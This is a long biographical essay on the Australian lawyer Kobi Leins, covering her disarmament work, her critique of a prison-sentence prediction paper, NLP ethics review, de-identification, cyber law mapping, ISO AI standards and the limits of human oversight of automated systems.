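# Kobi Leins: International Lawyer, Disarmament Scholar and Digital Ethics Researcher

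## Who is Kobi Leins, and how did a commercial lawyer come to work on disarmament and AI?

Kobi Leins is an Australian international lawyer who has worked on disarmament for the United Nations, on the ethics of computer science at the University of Melbourne and, more recently, on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In her doctoral thesis, which later became a book, she argued that existing law limits weapons that use nanomaterials, which have structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size and can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. She came to AI from arms control, where governments have long had to deal with dual use, the possibility that research or technology made for one purpose will be used for a harmful or military one.

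### Out of commercial law

Leins trained in law and began her career in commercial practice. The Org's *Kobi Leins*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, mentions degrees from Monash University in Melbourne and the Freie Universität Berlin, without subjects or dates. The profiles on institutions' own sites don't give subjects or dates either. In May 2022, Leins said on a podcast of the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, that before working with weapons scientists she had written a paper on dictatorships and humour in Germany and the fall of the Wall, which would fit with time spent in Berlin.

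In 2004, Leins became a legal officer at the UN Compensation Commission in Geneva, "having escaped commercial law to do so", according to STEM Women's *Kobi Leins*, a profile in an Australian directory of women in science and technology. The Commission handled claims against Iraq for losses from its invasion and occupation of Kuwait, and Leins analysed and presented claims for environmental damage. (The profile dates the invasion to 1991, but Iraq invaded in August 1990 and the war ended in 1991.) The move may have been a smaller change for a commercial lawyer than it sounds, since a compensation claim over polluted land still requires proof of a loss, its cause and its amount. She was still concerned with the subject in 2020, when she called for new treaties, mainly to protect the environment in war.

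In 2005 Leins began working on disarmament. Her task was to make states, scientists and other interested parties aware of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), and to get them to comply.

### The laws of war and the two weapons treaties

Both treaties exist alongside the older laws of war, which limit how states and armed groups may fight. Lawyers also call these laws international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict. They consist of the Geneva Conventions, the Hague Conventions and customary law, according to IDSA's *ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross)* (2009), a short guide from an Indian defence institute. Together they set out the duties that warring states, neutral states and individuals have to one another and to protected people, usually civilians.

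Every such rule is a compromise. Leins (2020), in *International Law Applicable to the Use of Nanomaterials in War*, illustrated this with a 1.8-million-year-old hominid skull from Georgia. The hominid had lost all but one tooth and must have lived on food that others provided, while a stockpile of rounded stones found near the skull was probably a store of weapons. On this account, states want to be able to defend themselves, but they also want some care for others to survive even in war.

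A rule of customary international law binds states whether or not a treaty contains it. For a rule to become custom, states must follow it in a pattern that the International Court of Justice has required to be "both extensive and virtually uniform", and they must do so because they regard it as law, a condition known as *opinio juris*. Custom matters most for states that stay outside a treaty. When Leins wrote, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had neither signed nor ratified the CWC, and Israel had signed without ratifying. If the ban on using chemical weapons is custom, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Leins both hold, it binds those four as well. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia lent support to that view in 1995, in the case of Duško Tadić, when it found a general consensus that the ban also covers civil wars.

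The BWC, which opened for signature in 1972, addressed a gap in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. Many states also reserved a right to reply in kind if an enemy used them first. Under the BWC, a state may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of a type or in a quantity that has no protective, medical or other peaceful justification. Because the test is one of purpose, a laboratory may keep a pathogen to make a vaccine but not to fill a shell. This makes the treaty broad but hard to police, especially as it has no inspectors. In its *Report on "Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity"*, the ICRC complained that states had failed to agree on a protocol for monitoring compliance. In September 2002 it launched an appeal urging governments, scientists, doctors and industry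 to act.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a stronger treaty than the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers through the 1980s, and on its own Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988, made states willing to negotiate it. The CWC, in force since April 1997, bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out inspections under it, and a scientific board advises the organisation's head on new developments in chemistry. By Leins's count, the CWC had 192 member states and the BWC had 178.

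Implementing the CWC is harder than joining it. The treaty binds states, but companies, laboratories and shippers handle the chemicals, many of which have ordinary uses, so a single law against chemical weapons is not enough. A government has to allow certain substances in certain amounts for certain purposes and prohibit everything else, which takes import and export controls, policing and rules for scientific work, as Leins explained on the Carnegie Council podcast. Customs officers need the power to hold shipments, and prosecutors need an offence to charge. Even a full set of laws achieves little, she added, unless somebody reviews what crosses the border, and many small states that joined the treaties lack the money or staff to do so.

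To address this problem, Leins prepared a matrix for reviewing whether a country's domestic law complies with the CWC. A grid suits this task because a missing rule is hard to spot when the obligations are spread across many statutes and ministries. It is harder to judge how much difference the matrix made. According to STEM Women, many states adopted it, but the profile doesn't list any of them. Carnegie Council's *Kobi Leins* contains almost the same sentence, so the two count as one piece of evidence, which probably comes from Leins.

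### New York, and the undated Red Cross years

In 2006 Leins moved to New York and into human rights work. At the International Service for Human Rights, a non-governmental organisation, she pressed for a declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples. The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* on 13 September 2007, by 143 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The declaration does not bind states as a treaty would, though lawyers may cite it as evidence of what states accept as law, one of the two elements of customary international law. Nobody can say how much Leins contributed to the result. She may already have left for the UN Secretariat by the time of the vote. Her duties and dates there are not on record.

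The Red Cross work is even harder to date. STEM Women, Carnegie Council and The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics, all say Leins managed programmes and teams for the UN and the ICRC in administrative law, humanitarian law, human rights and disarmament, but none gives a year. The 2005 post may have been with the Red Cross, though this is a guess because the profiles do not name the employer. The outreach to scientists that year looks much like what the ICRC had asked for in its 2002 appeal, and Leins still speaks of a "web of prevention", a Red Cross idea in which scientists who understand the risks of their own work reinforce the law.

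### Melbourne, London and the fellowships

In the acknowledgements of the doctoral thesis, Leins thanked Treasa Dunworth, a specialist in disarmament law, for recommending a doctorate fifteen years earlier, and added, "If only I had listened." Leins finally began one out of irritation with conferences on new weapons, where the organisers left nanotechnology to a short last session, along with quantum and cyber, and people kept repeating that no law applied.

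Leins had begun the work by May 2015, when, as a postgraduate student in a Melbourne programme on the regulation of emerging military technology, she presented *"Nano-enhanced" weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2015) at a conference in Arizona. Alison Duxbury and Christine Parker supervised the thesis at Melbourne Law School. The Faye Marles Scholarship supported it from 2016 to 2018, as did the James and Valerie McNiff Scholarships in 2016 and 2018. Before that, the Defence Science Institute, an Australian body that connects universities with defence research, had paid for the first steps and supplied experts and technical help. This defence funding is relevant because Leins has since insisted that people ask who funds research and for what purpose. She disclosed the funding, and she concluded that states should legally review any weapon containing nanomaterials, which would place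 more demands on armed forces.

The thesis is dated 1 May 2020, but the university's listing, Leins (2019), dates it a year earlier. Leins most likely submitted it for examination in 2019 and finished the final version in May 2020, though neither record confirms this. Cambridge University Press published the book, *New War Technologies and International Law*, in 2022.

Leins had already moved to Melbourne's engineering school as a senior research fellow in digital ethics by the time she submitted her thesis, according to an old STEM Women profile. She has since left that post. Carnegie Council describes it in the past tense, and in May 2022 Leins spoke of having been "the only lawyer in two computer science and engineering schools". The second school was probably at another university, since *Dr Kobi Leins*, a profile from the Australian automated decision-making research centre ADM+S, mentions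 faculties at two universities. She later took jobs in industry.

King's College London gave Leins an honorary post in its Department of War Studies, but her profiles differ on the title. The Conversation lists her as "Honorary Senior Fellow", while Fifteen Eighty Four's *Kobi Leins*, an author note on the Cambridge University Press blog, lists her as "Visiting Senior Research Fellow". According to Saxton's *Kobi Leins*, a speakers' bureau page, she appeared at a Geneva summit in 2022 as a visiting honorary research fellow of the department's Centre for Science and Security Studies. These titles seem to refer to one appointment, which Leins held by 2022 and which no profile describes as ended.

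Her non-resident fellowship at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in Geneva has ended, though several biographies still present it as current. It had begun by around 2020, when her Melbourne fellowship profile was written. The United States Studies Centre's *Dr Kobi Leins* describes her as a "former" fellow. The fellowship probably ended in 2022 or later, because ADM+S lists it as current next to the published book. She has also left Carnegie Council's advisory board. The heading of the Council's page now reads "Former Member", although the old text below it and the United States Studies Centre still describe her as a member. Her two remaining affiliations are a non-resident fellowship in emerging technology at the United States Studies Centre in Sydney and an affiliate membership of ADM+S.

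### An outsider who translates

When asked in 2022 how scientists and diplomats get on, Leins described her own career. She had nearly always been the only woman in the room, one of two, or the only person from outside the main group. "I think I have specialized in being an outsider," she said. She told the Carnegie Council that people think in the terms of whatever they studied first, so a treaty lawyer and a chemist can sit through the same meeting without understanding each other. Generalists can help them do so, and Leins wants institutions to give generalists more say.

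Leins recalls a defence conference where she met a scientist whose research aimed to block enzymes in the human body, which can kill. When she asked whether he had thought about how somebody might use his research, he replied that it was really interesting. She also faults policymakers whose standing makes them unwilling to ask a question that might look stupid.

There may be limits to how much a translator can do. A generalist depends on specialists to get the science right. Leins relied on experts whom the Defence Science Institute supplied, and she readily says that others know far more about the nanoscale. Even an outsider who is understood may not be heeded, and she has no authority over a laboratory's budget. The best precedent Leins offers is the conversation biologists have already had about misuse, which she said was less successful than it could have been but better than no conversation.

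In practice, Leins mostly brings to the role a habit of listing what law exists before anyone asks for more. "My book is a map," she said on the podcast, recalling that academics had told her that mapping was not an academic project and that she should use more academic words. She went on to map Australian law on cyber security too. Carnegie Council describes three phases of that project: a public online guide to the existing law, a search for gaps in it, and a matrix that other countries could use to do the same for their own laws.

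## Who should decide which AI research is acceptable?

At Melbourne, Leins worked among computer scientists, whose field had few of the controls she knew from weapons law. In 2019, the call for papers at a leading conference in natural language processing (NLP), which builds systems to analyse or produce human language, covered matters such as originality and anonymity but gave reviewers no grounds for judging a paper's ethics. One paper at that conference described a program that predicts prison sentences. Leins and two Melbourne computer scientists, Lau and Baldwin, used it as a test case in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020), asking whether the conference should have published it, who should have decided, and on what basis.

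### A program that predicts prison terms

For *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (2019), Chen, Cai and colleagues collected 238,749 criminal cases from a public website of the Supreme People's Court of China. Each record pairs the prosecutor's account of events with the charges and the sentence for each charge. In the paper's example, a man got into a fight in a bar, bit a policeman at the station, and received 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 months for obstructing public affairs.

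The program reads the prosecutor's account separately for each charge. It turns every word into a list of numbers, then multiplies each number by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the charge, so that details irrelevant to the charge have little effect. It repeats this filtering, which worked best with three rounds, and then produces a term in months. For the total sentence, it averages the longest term and the sum of all the terms, up to a limit of 240 months. Two terms of 12 months give (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 months.

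The program was more accurate than every alternative Chen and colleagues tested, but it predicted the exact total sentence in only 8.6% of cases and came within 20% of it in only 40.4%. The prosecutor's account omits some legally relevant facts, such as some previous convictions. Chen and colleagues also warned about bias in past sentences and about judges relying too heavily on the program. They recommended it for a "Review Phase", in which other judges check the presiding judge's decision and the program serves as one more anonymous checker.

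### Questions about the data

Leins and colleagues began with questions about the data, and they drew these questions from two existing proposals, datasheets and data statements. A data statement is a structured description of where a dataset came from, whom it represents and what risks it carries.

The answers were mostly unfavourable. The paper did not mention telling the defendants or court officials about the project, or any ethics review. The only protection for defendants was the removal of first names. Surnames and places remained, which could be enough to identify somebody from a small town or an ethnic minority. The records also contained details about victims. The training treated the judges' sentences as correct answers, but nobody had documented who the judges were. This matters because studies in other countries have found demographic bias in legal decisions. If a court reopened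 a case and cleared the defendant, the dataset would still list that person as guilty.

Some of these findings are weaker than others, since a paper that mentions no ethics review may still have had one. But the point about reopened cases is stronger than Leins and colleagues realised. They assumed that the Supreme People's Court had decided the cases itself, leaving no possibility of appeal. It almost certainly had not, because a supreme court would not try a hundred thousand minor cases such as bar fights. The website publishes judgments from courts at every level, and defendants can appeal against most of them.

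Leins and colleagues found "a level of ethical naivety and insensitivity" in the paper but said they did not want to shame its authors. They conceded that other researchers had published similar datasets, including one on human rights cases that they thought was closer to a social good but also poorly documented.

### GPT-2, bird flu and the intended use

Leins and colleagues then turned to dual use. In February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model that could write news stories, but released only a small version for fear that people would use it to produce propaganda. Many researchers objected, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger versions in stages while it studied misuse with outside organisations. It found little evidence of misuse and released the full model that November. Leins and colleagues praised the effort but pointed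 out that it was voluntary and that few institutions had the resources to copy it. A data statement would hardly have helped, because the worry was about what people could make the model write.

Their other precedent came from biology. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had made the H5N1 bird flu virus pass between ferrets, which suggested that it might also spread between people. When he submitted the work to an American journal, the Dutch government required an export licence, which it later granted. A body outside the discipline therefore had legal power over publication, whereas no such power existed over the prison-term paper. Leins and colleagues also accepted that algorithms are unlikely to spread like viruses or to kill. The comparison therefore gives computer scientists no procedure to borrow, but it does show that biologists had to face the question earlier and that the state was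 involved in answering it.

Leins and colleagues recognised that neither precedent fits the sentencing program very well. The fear with GPT-2 and the ferrets was that somebody would misuse useful research, whereas they argued that the main problem with the sentencing program was its primary use. They asked how much weight judges should give the program even if it only advised them, and what biases it had learned. They suggested that decisions about liberty, and perhaps life and death, deserve more consideration than an algorithm can give, so courts arguably should not use one at all.

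This is the paper's best argument because it holds even without misuse, but it is underdeveloped. Leins and colleagues cite evidence of bias among human judges but never ask whether a second check might catch some of it. A program that flags unusually harsh sentences for review could help defendants, provided it doesn't just repeat the harshness of earlier courts.

Their proposals were modest. Papers that introduce a dataset should include a data statement. Code and model releases might need a structured risk assessment, a plan for managing any risks it found, and perhaps an entry in a central registry. Computer scientists should learn to do a basic ethical self-assessment. They left open what to do about older datasets. They doubted that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the scholarly body that runs the main NLP conferences, should act as an ethical gatekeeper or had the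 resources to do so. They never said outright whether the conference should have rejected the prison-term paper.

### The case for academic freedom

A legal scholar and a computer scientist replied the following year. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, defended both the research and its publication. (They had an interest in the matter, since they had helped to create the human rights dataset that Leins and colleagues discussed.)

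They begin with academic freedom, which they define as scholars' freedom to choose their topics and standards without undue outside pressure. One can defend it by its results, since open inquiry is more likely to reach the truth, or as a right, on the view that knowledge is worth pursuing for its own sake and that blocking research violates the researcher's integrity. On either view, they argue, an ethical assessment should start from a presumption that the research may go ahead. To overturn that presumption, an objector has to show a harm that is real and significantly probable, not just a speculative one.

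Tsarapatsanis and Aletras say the objections to Chen and colleagues fail that test. They argue that Leins and colleagues offered no evidence that China meant to let an algorithm decide sentences, and that any risk to defendants came mainly from the court, which had already published the judgments. They also question why a researcher in Singapore should follow a European rule. Privacy norms are strict in the European Union and Australia but much looser in other places, and the West has an old tradition of publishing trials so that people can see how the state uses its power. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras use the term "moralism" for demands on researchers that go beyond the law and a few minimal norms, such as not harming others.

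Several of these points are sound. Leins and colleagues said the dataset could expose people to harm but did not estimate how likely that was. They gave no weight to the freedom or value of the research. They also assumed a demanding idea of privacy, though a reader elsewhere might reasonably think that public judgments protect defendants from the courts.

In their reply, Tsarapatsanis and Aletras wrongly treat courts' use of the program as a dual-use risk, something that others might do later with an academic exercise, and call the chance "almost completely theoretical". Chen and colleagues, who designed the program, had themselves recommended it to judges, although it was uncertain whether any court would follow the recommendation. Leins and colleagues had also said that dual use was not the main issue.

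Tsarapatsanis and Aletras's answer on reopened cases also fails to address the original concern. They consider the tiny chance that a case reopens and the dataset then sways the judge. Leins and colleagues were worried that a cleared person would stay on record as guilty, which can happen whenever a case reopens, whether or not the dataset sways the judge.

The burden of proof should depend on what the objector is asking for. It is reasonable to demand strong evidence from someone who wants to ban a paper, but much less so from someone who wants documentation, because only the researchers know what they collected, what they removed and whether an ethics board saw the plan. Leins and colleagues mostly proposed documentation, which a researcher can supply and still publish.

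Neither side showed whether a court had adopted this model, but courts do use related tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court barred AI from deciding cases in place of judges but allowed judges and those who supervise trials to use its output as a reference. Chen and colleagues had a similar role in mind, so the reply's confidence that the risks were remote looks misplaced.

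### Conferences as gatekeepers

The ACL has become a gatekeeper despite the doubts of Leins and colleagues. From 2020, the organisers of its EMNLP conference reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. In December 2021, the association's shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, introduced a single checklist on ethics, social impact and reproducibility (*Arr Changes December*, 2021). Authors had to complete it to appear at the 2022 conference of the association's North American chapter, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. The checklist draws partly on Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021), who had proposed a list of questions about responsible data use so that reviewers would apply a consistent standard.

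Reviewers can now flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, ethics reviewers should base their objections on the association's code, avoid relying on national laws, since the authors may live elsewhere, and remember that ethical norms vary between cultures. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras had asked for similar flexibility. Bender (2024) used the prison-term paper and the critique by Leins and colleagues as a case study in teaching slides on ethics review.

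It is less clear that the checklist makes researchers think. Since EMNLP 2025, conferences have published the completed forms with the papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* and report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. "Dismissed" may be too strong, because they count only 223 "no" answers to that question among the 1,809 main-track papers, so most of the others counted as dismissing risks probably ticked "not applicable". One in six of those who answered "no" left the explanation blank, which is more telling. In the main track, 281 forms contradicted themselves, for example by denying that the work used any datasets or other artefacts and then describing their documentation. Jinnath and Zhao also say Leins and colleagues found that most NLP systems carry dual-use or data risks,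 but that study examined only one system and could not have shown this.

Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that ethics review often comes too late. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) examined papers that were flagged on ethical grounds by reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and then rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues traced 446 of these to later public versions. The authors had changed nothing relevant to the concern in 217 and mainly the wording in another 153. They had changed the methods or procedures in question in only 76, or 17%. The study can't count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, and some flags may have been mistaken. Still, researchers have usually collected the data and run the experiments before reviewers see a paper. Nishi and colleagues want ethics review to happen earlier and authors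 to disclose past flags when they resubmit.

Researchers also disagree about what dual use covers. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) restricts the term to malicious reuse of work made without harmful intent. Citing Leins and colleagues, it excludes systems whose primary use is harmful. The distinction is sound, but a checklist based on it would not cover the problem that Leins and colleagues thought most serious in the sentencing program.

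More recent work shows concern about misuse but little agreement on limits. In the research on language-system security surveyed for *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), misuse was the harm mentioned most often, appearing in 37% of works. When the ACL's board asked its special interest groups about dual use, van Miltenburg sent the questions to a mailing list of 400 to 500 researchers on text generation, and only 23 replied (*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, 2025). Seven of them thought that some topics were ethically or legally out of bounds, citing examples such as impersonation, manipulative text and military applications. One respondent called the question about harms ridiculous, since one could ask the same of a hammer. With so few replies, the survey can't show what the field believes, although the low response may itself indicate how much the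 subject interests people.

### Why removing names is often not enough

The prison-term dataset also illustrates a problem that Leins had written about with the computer scientist Chris Culnane. In *Misconceptions in Privacy Protection and Regulation* (2020), they asked why law and policy, especially in Australia, still depend on de-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details, when it has repeatedly failed in practice.

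It fails because the remaining details can still identify a person. Suppose a hospital deletes patients' names but keeps their dates of birth, postcodes and dates of treatment. Anyone who finds some of those details alongside a name, for example in a news report about an accident, can look for the one record that matches. In 2017, Culnane and two Melbourne colleagues had shown that they could identify patients in Medicare billing records that the Australian government had published as anonymous.

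In a 2023 United States Studies Centre podcast, *Nanomaterials, international standards, AI and data ethics with Dr Kobi Leins*, Leins said that three data points are basically enough to re-identify a person. That depends on the data points. Sex, year of birth and home city would leave thousands of candidates, while an exact birth date and a small postcode might leave one. She also said that a company that knows somebody's age, family and habits can target that person without learning their name. A privacy law with a narrow definition of personal information may not cover this.

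The same reasoning weakens the defence that the Chinese judgments were already public. Publishing a single judgment lets people scrutinise a court, but a structured file of 238,749 judgments is far easier to search and match against other data. The researchers therefore added some risk, even if nobody has measured it.

### Mapping the law that already exists

Leins's other Melbourne project began with a map by the consultancy Deloitte and the German industry federation BDI, which listed Australia as having "no dedicated cyber security law". AustLII's *Cyber Law Mapping Project* concedes that this was literally true, but it was misleading because rules on privacy, telecommunications, consumer protection, crime and critical infrastructure served much of the same purpose. With Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor in Sydney, Leins conceived the Australian Cyber Law Map, a free wiki in which invited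 experts explain each area and link to the legislation. The contributors don't vouch for its accuracy or completeness, and they ask readers to send corrections.

The map continued after her post at Melbourne ended. In *Mapping Australia's Cyber Laws*, Hodgkinson and Bennett Moses (2025) describe recent additions on data-breach lawsuits, a new offence of doxxing (publishing someone's private details to harm them) and the Cyber Security Act 2024, Australia's first dedicated cyber security statute. They don't mention the search for gaps or the matrix for other countries that the project originally promised.

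Leins's best answer to the academics who told her that mapping was not scholarship is political. "Saying we need new law is often a way to deflect from existing law," she said on the 2023 podcast. A company gains time by calling its technology unregulated, and a list of the statutes that already bind it removes that excuse. Making the list also takes legal judgement, since someone has to argue that a company director's general duties extend to cyber security before including them. But the list can't show whether anyone enforces the rules or whether they are adequate, and the Australian parliament evidently decided in 2024 that the existing rules were inadequate.

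## How does Leins think AI should be governed in organisations and in war?

Since leaving Melbourne, Leins has worked mostly on AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks that determine which AI systems an organisation uses and who is responsible for them. Much of this work rests on documents that no parliament has voted on, unlike the laws in the cyber law map. She is a technical expert for Standards Australia, the national standards body, on the AI standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to a profile by the Geneva foundation GESDA, she co-founded a group on responsible innovation in the life sciences with the IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards. She has also advised Carnegie Council's AI and Equality Initiative.

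Her jobs in industry are less well documented. The United States Studies Centre introduced her on its 2023 podcast as having worked in data ethics at NAB, one of Australia's largest banks. The Org is the only source for her title there, Associate Director of Data Ethics, and for another job as Head of AI Ethics and Governance at Bupa, a health insurer. Because The Org is a third-party directory and gives no dates, the titles are probable at best.

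### What a standard can compel

ISO's AI standards come from SC 42, a committee ISO shares with its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission. Member countries approve a project and nominate experts, who write drafts. National bodies then comment and vote on each draft, with one vote per country. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

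In Australia anyone with the expertise can apply to take part, while some other countries admit only people the government chooses. The work is unpaid and meetings can start at two in the morning. Leins told the United States Studies Centre that this attracts people who care and have no agenda. It may also attract people whose employers pay them to attend, since a software company can spare an employee more easily than a welfare charity can.

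Standards are voluntary, and Leins calls them a soft form of power. In 2023 she was looking forward to ISO's management standard for AI, which appeared that December as ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that adopts it has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, train staff and keep reviewing all of this. An auditor can then certify the organisation. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and doesn't show that any particular system is fair or safe. A standard becomes binding when a customer's contract or a law requires it.

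Leins opposes the second of these for Australia. She argues that regulation sets a limit nobody may cross, while a standard should encourage people towards their best behaviour. But this leaves the companies that most need the standard free to ignore it. The distinction is also less clear than she suggests, because an auditor can only check definite requirements, and a list of those is a minimum. The European Union has taken the opposite approach. Under its AI Act, a company that follows approved European standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. In 2023 Leins wondered whether Europe would adopt ISO's standards or write its own, and European bodies have since drafted their own standard for the quality management that the Act requires.

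### One review at the start

The podcast's host also credited Leins with work on ISO's standard for assessing the impact of an AI system, and she accepted the description. It is unclear which parts, if any, she wrote. She explained why she cared about the standard by describing how a project in a large company goes through a security review, then a privacy review, and perhaps a human rights review. By the time it reached data ethics, which was her job, many teams just wanted a box ticked.

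Leins said that an annex to the standard replaces this queue with a joint review at the beginning. Reviewers from every discipline establish what the system is, what data it uses, what it connects to, how someone might repurpose it and how the organisation will retire it. Leins wants such reviews to cover all systems, because if they cover only machine learning, data scientists will call their work basic modelling.

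Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, supports this point because its calculation used only simple division. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest, the average would be $1,000, so they would appear to have left $1,000 unreported in every fortnight without work. The agency automatically sent letters demanding an explanation, and debt notices soon followed.

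Leins criticised Robodebt in *AI for better or for worse, or AI at all?*, a chapter in Wouters, Blashki and Sykes's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She pointed out that a creditor has to prove a debt, but Robodebt made the debtor disprove it. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. That supports her view that existing law often covers new systems, although the government had ignored that law for four years.

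An early review would not necessarily have stopped it either. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. The lawyers lacked the power to halt it. Leins's demand that somebody own each decision is therefore more important than the order of the reviews. She told Carnegie Council that she got a job after saying in the interview that she didn't want to do "fluffy bunny ethics". In her view, ethics has to be granular, with identifiable people who decide about a tool and answer for it, and boards should say which risks they will tolerate.

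This takes people with the right training, and in 2023 Leins saw no pipeline for training them. She suggested licensing data scientists, as countries license doctors, but left open who would police the licences. The number of AI governance jobs grew by 17% in 2025, according to a Stanford report that Zweifel-Keegan discusses in *A view from DC*, but that figure doesn't show whether the people in those jobs can stop a project.

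### Whether to use AI at all

Before any review, Leins would ask whether the problem calls for automation, because she thinks no tool is neutral. People build it for a purpose, with somebody's money, and it then shapes what others can do. Her favourite example comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In his account, Robert Moses, who planned much of modern New York, built low overpasses that kept out buses and the poorer, often non-white people who relied on them. The example is shaky because, as the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999, the parkways banned buses anyway, so the height of the bridges made little difference. Robodebt is a better example, since its formula harmed people with irregular work but not those with steady wages, whatever its designers intended.

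In the 2019 chapter, Leins also drew on Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a therapist by asking people to say more. Weizenbaum was disturbed by how seriously his secretary took it, and later argued that AI should not replace people in work that requires respect and care. Leins agrees that computers are unfit for some tasks. She also cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1972 that computers lacked human intuition. Machines have since done many of the things Dreyfus doubted they could do. Weizenbaum's objection still applies despite that progress because it concerns what people owe one another, though it is less useful when the alternative to a machine is no carer at all.

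Leins recently took up such a case in a talk for an aged-care conference on 6 May 2026. Ageing Australia's programme described a vision of AI that supports carers and frees their time for relationships, with guardrails that help organisations adopt it. This fits Weizenbaum's rule as long as AI does not replace the carers. However, the tone is much warmer than in 2019, and the summary describes thoughtful innovation as "a moral and strategic imperative", which leaves little room for deciding against it. Conference summaries are written to attract attendees, so this is weak evidence of a change of mind.

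### Can a person oversee the machine?

Organisations often respond to worries about automation by promising to keep a person "in the loop", where the system waits for a human decision, or "on the loop", where it acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. Leins and Anja Kaspersen, a senior fellow at Carnegie Council, argued in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) that believing in such oversight could be disastrous.

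Much of their case concerns what one person can know. The loop includes sensors, machinery, software and data that is often old or poor, and nobody understands all of it. Few people could read the code while it runs, and fewer have the security clearance to do so. The system may act within milliseconds, and a remote supervisor also has to cope with network delays and missing information. People who monitor a machine that nearly always works get bored and start to assume it can't fail. As automation spreads, they lose the skills needed to notice a fault. The supervisor usually comes from a narrow group, unlike the people the system affects, and may not have the standing to overrule something profitable.

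The point about boredom has the longest research record. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare irregular jumps, and they began to miss more of them within half an hour.

Leins and Kaspersen contrast today's supervisors with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. They say Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, but that is roughly how long a missile would have taken to arrive, and he had to report well before then. A bigger problem for their argument is that Petrov resembles the supervisor they say will fail. He was watching a largely automatic system, under great time pressure, and could not inspect its software. He got it right partly because an attack with five missiles made no sense and ground radar showed nothing. A supervisor may therefore not need to understand every component,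 provided they have separate evidence to check and are allowed to disbelieve the machine. One case, in which luck played a part, is a poor basis for policy, but it suggests that designers can make oversight better or worse.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article, cites railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as other fields where regulators have successfully governed people and machines together. It draws lessons from them about technology design, staff behaviour and the surrounding organisation. The label "human in the loop" also covers very different arrangements. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo, Müller and colleagues distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and close involvement throughout. They find a trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and explaining the AI technically. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues observe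 in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that in several supposed human-in-the-loop systems, the person is in control and the AI only assists.

The seven points are strong objections to relying on a person who only monitors a fast weapon, but much weaker objections to relying on a doctor or judge who has days to think. Robodebt again supports this distinction. Staff used to check income mismatches by hand, and the scheme largely removed them from the process. Leins herself counted the lack of human contact among its harms.

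Leins and Kaspersen would rather involve experts from many disciplines throughout a system's design and life. They expect this to achieve far more than a human on the loop, but they offer no evidence for the comparison, and an organisation can do both. In its *Data Ethics Principles*, NAB promises human oversight of AI-assisted decisions and accountability across the bank. There is no evidence that Leins helped write them.

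The idea remains central to policy. The Australian government's voluntary guidance for AI adoption, from October 2025, sets out six practices, beginning with deciding who is accountable and ending with maintaining human control. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic were in dispute, partly because Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons.

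### Power, and the charge of evil

In 2022, Leins told Carnegie Council that people avoid discussing power, by which she meant who funds what and for what purpose. The 2019 chapter gives examples. Uber entered the Australian market in defiance of taxi licensing, and more than 6,000 drivers sued. They won a settlement of about A$272 million in 2024. When American regulators fined Facebook US$5 billion over privacy breaches, its share price rose. Leins put the fine at about three months' revenue, but it was closer to one month's revenue and three months' profit, which strengthens her conclusion that such a company could absorb it.

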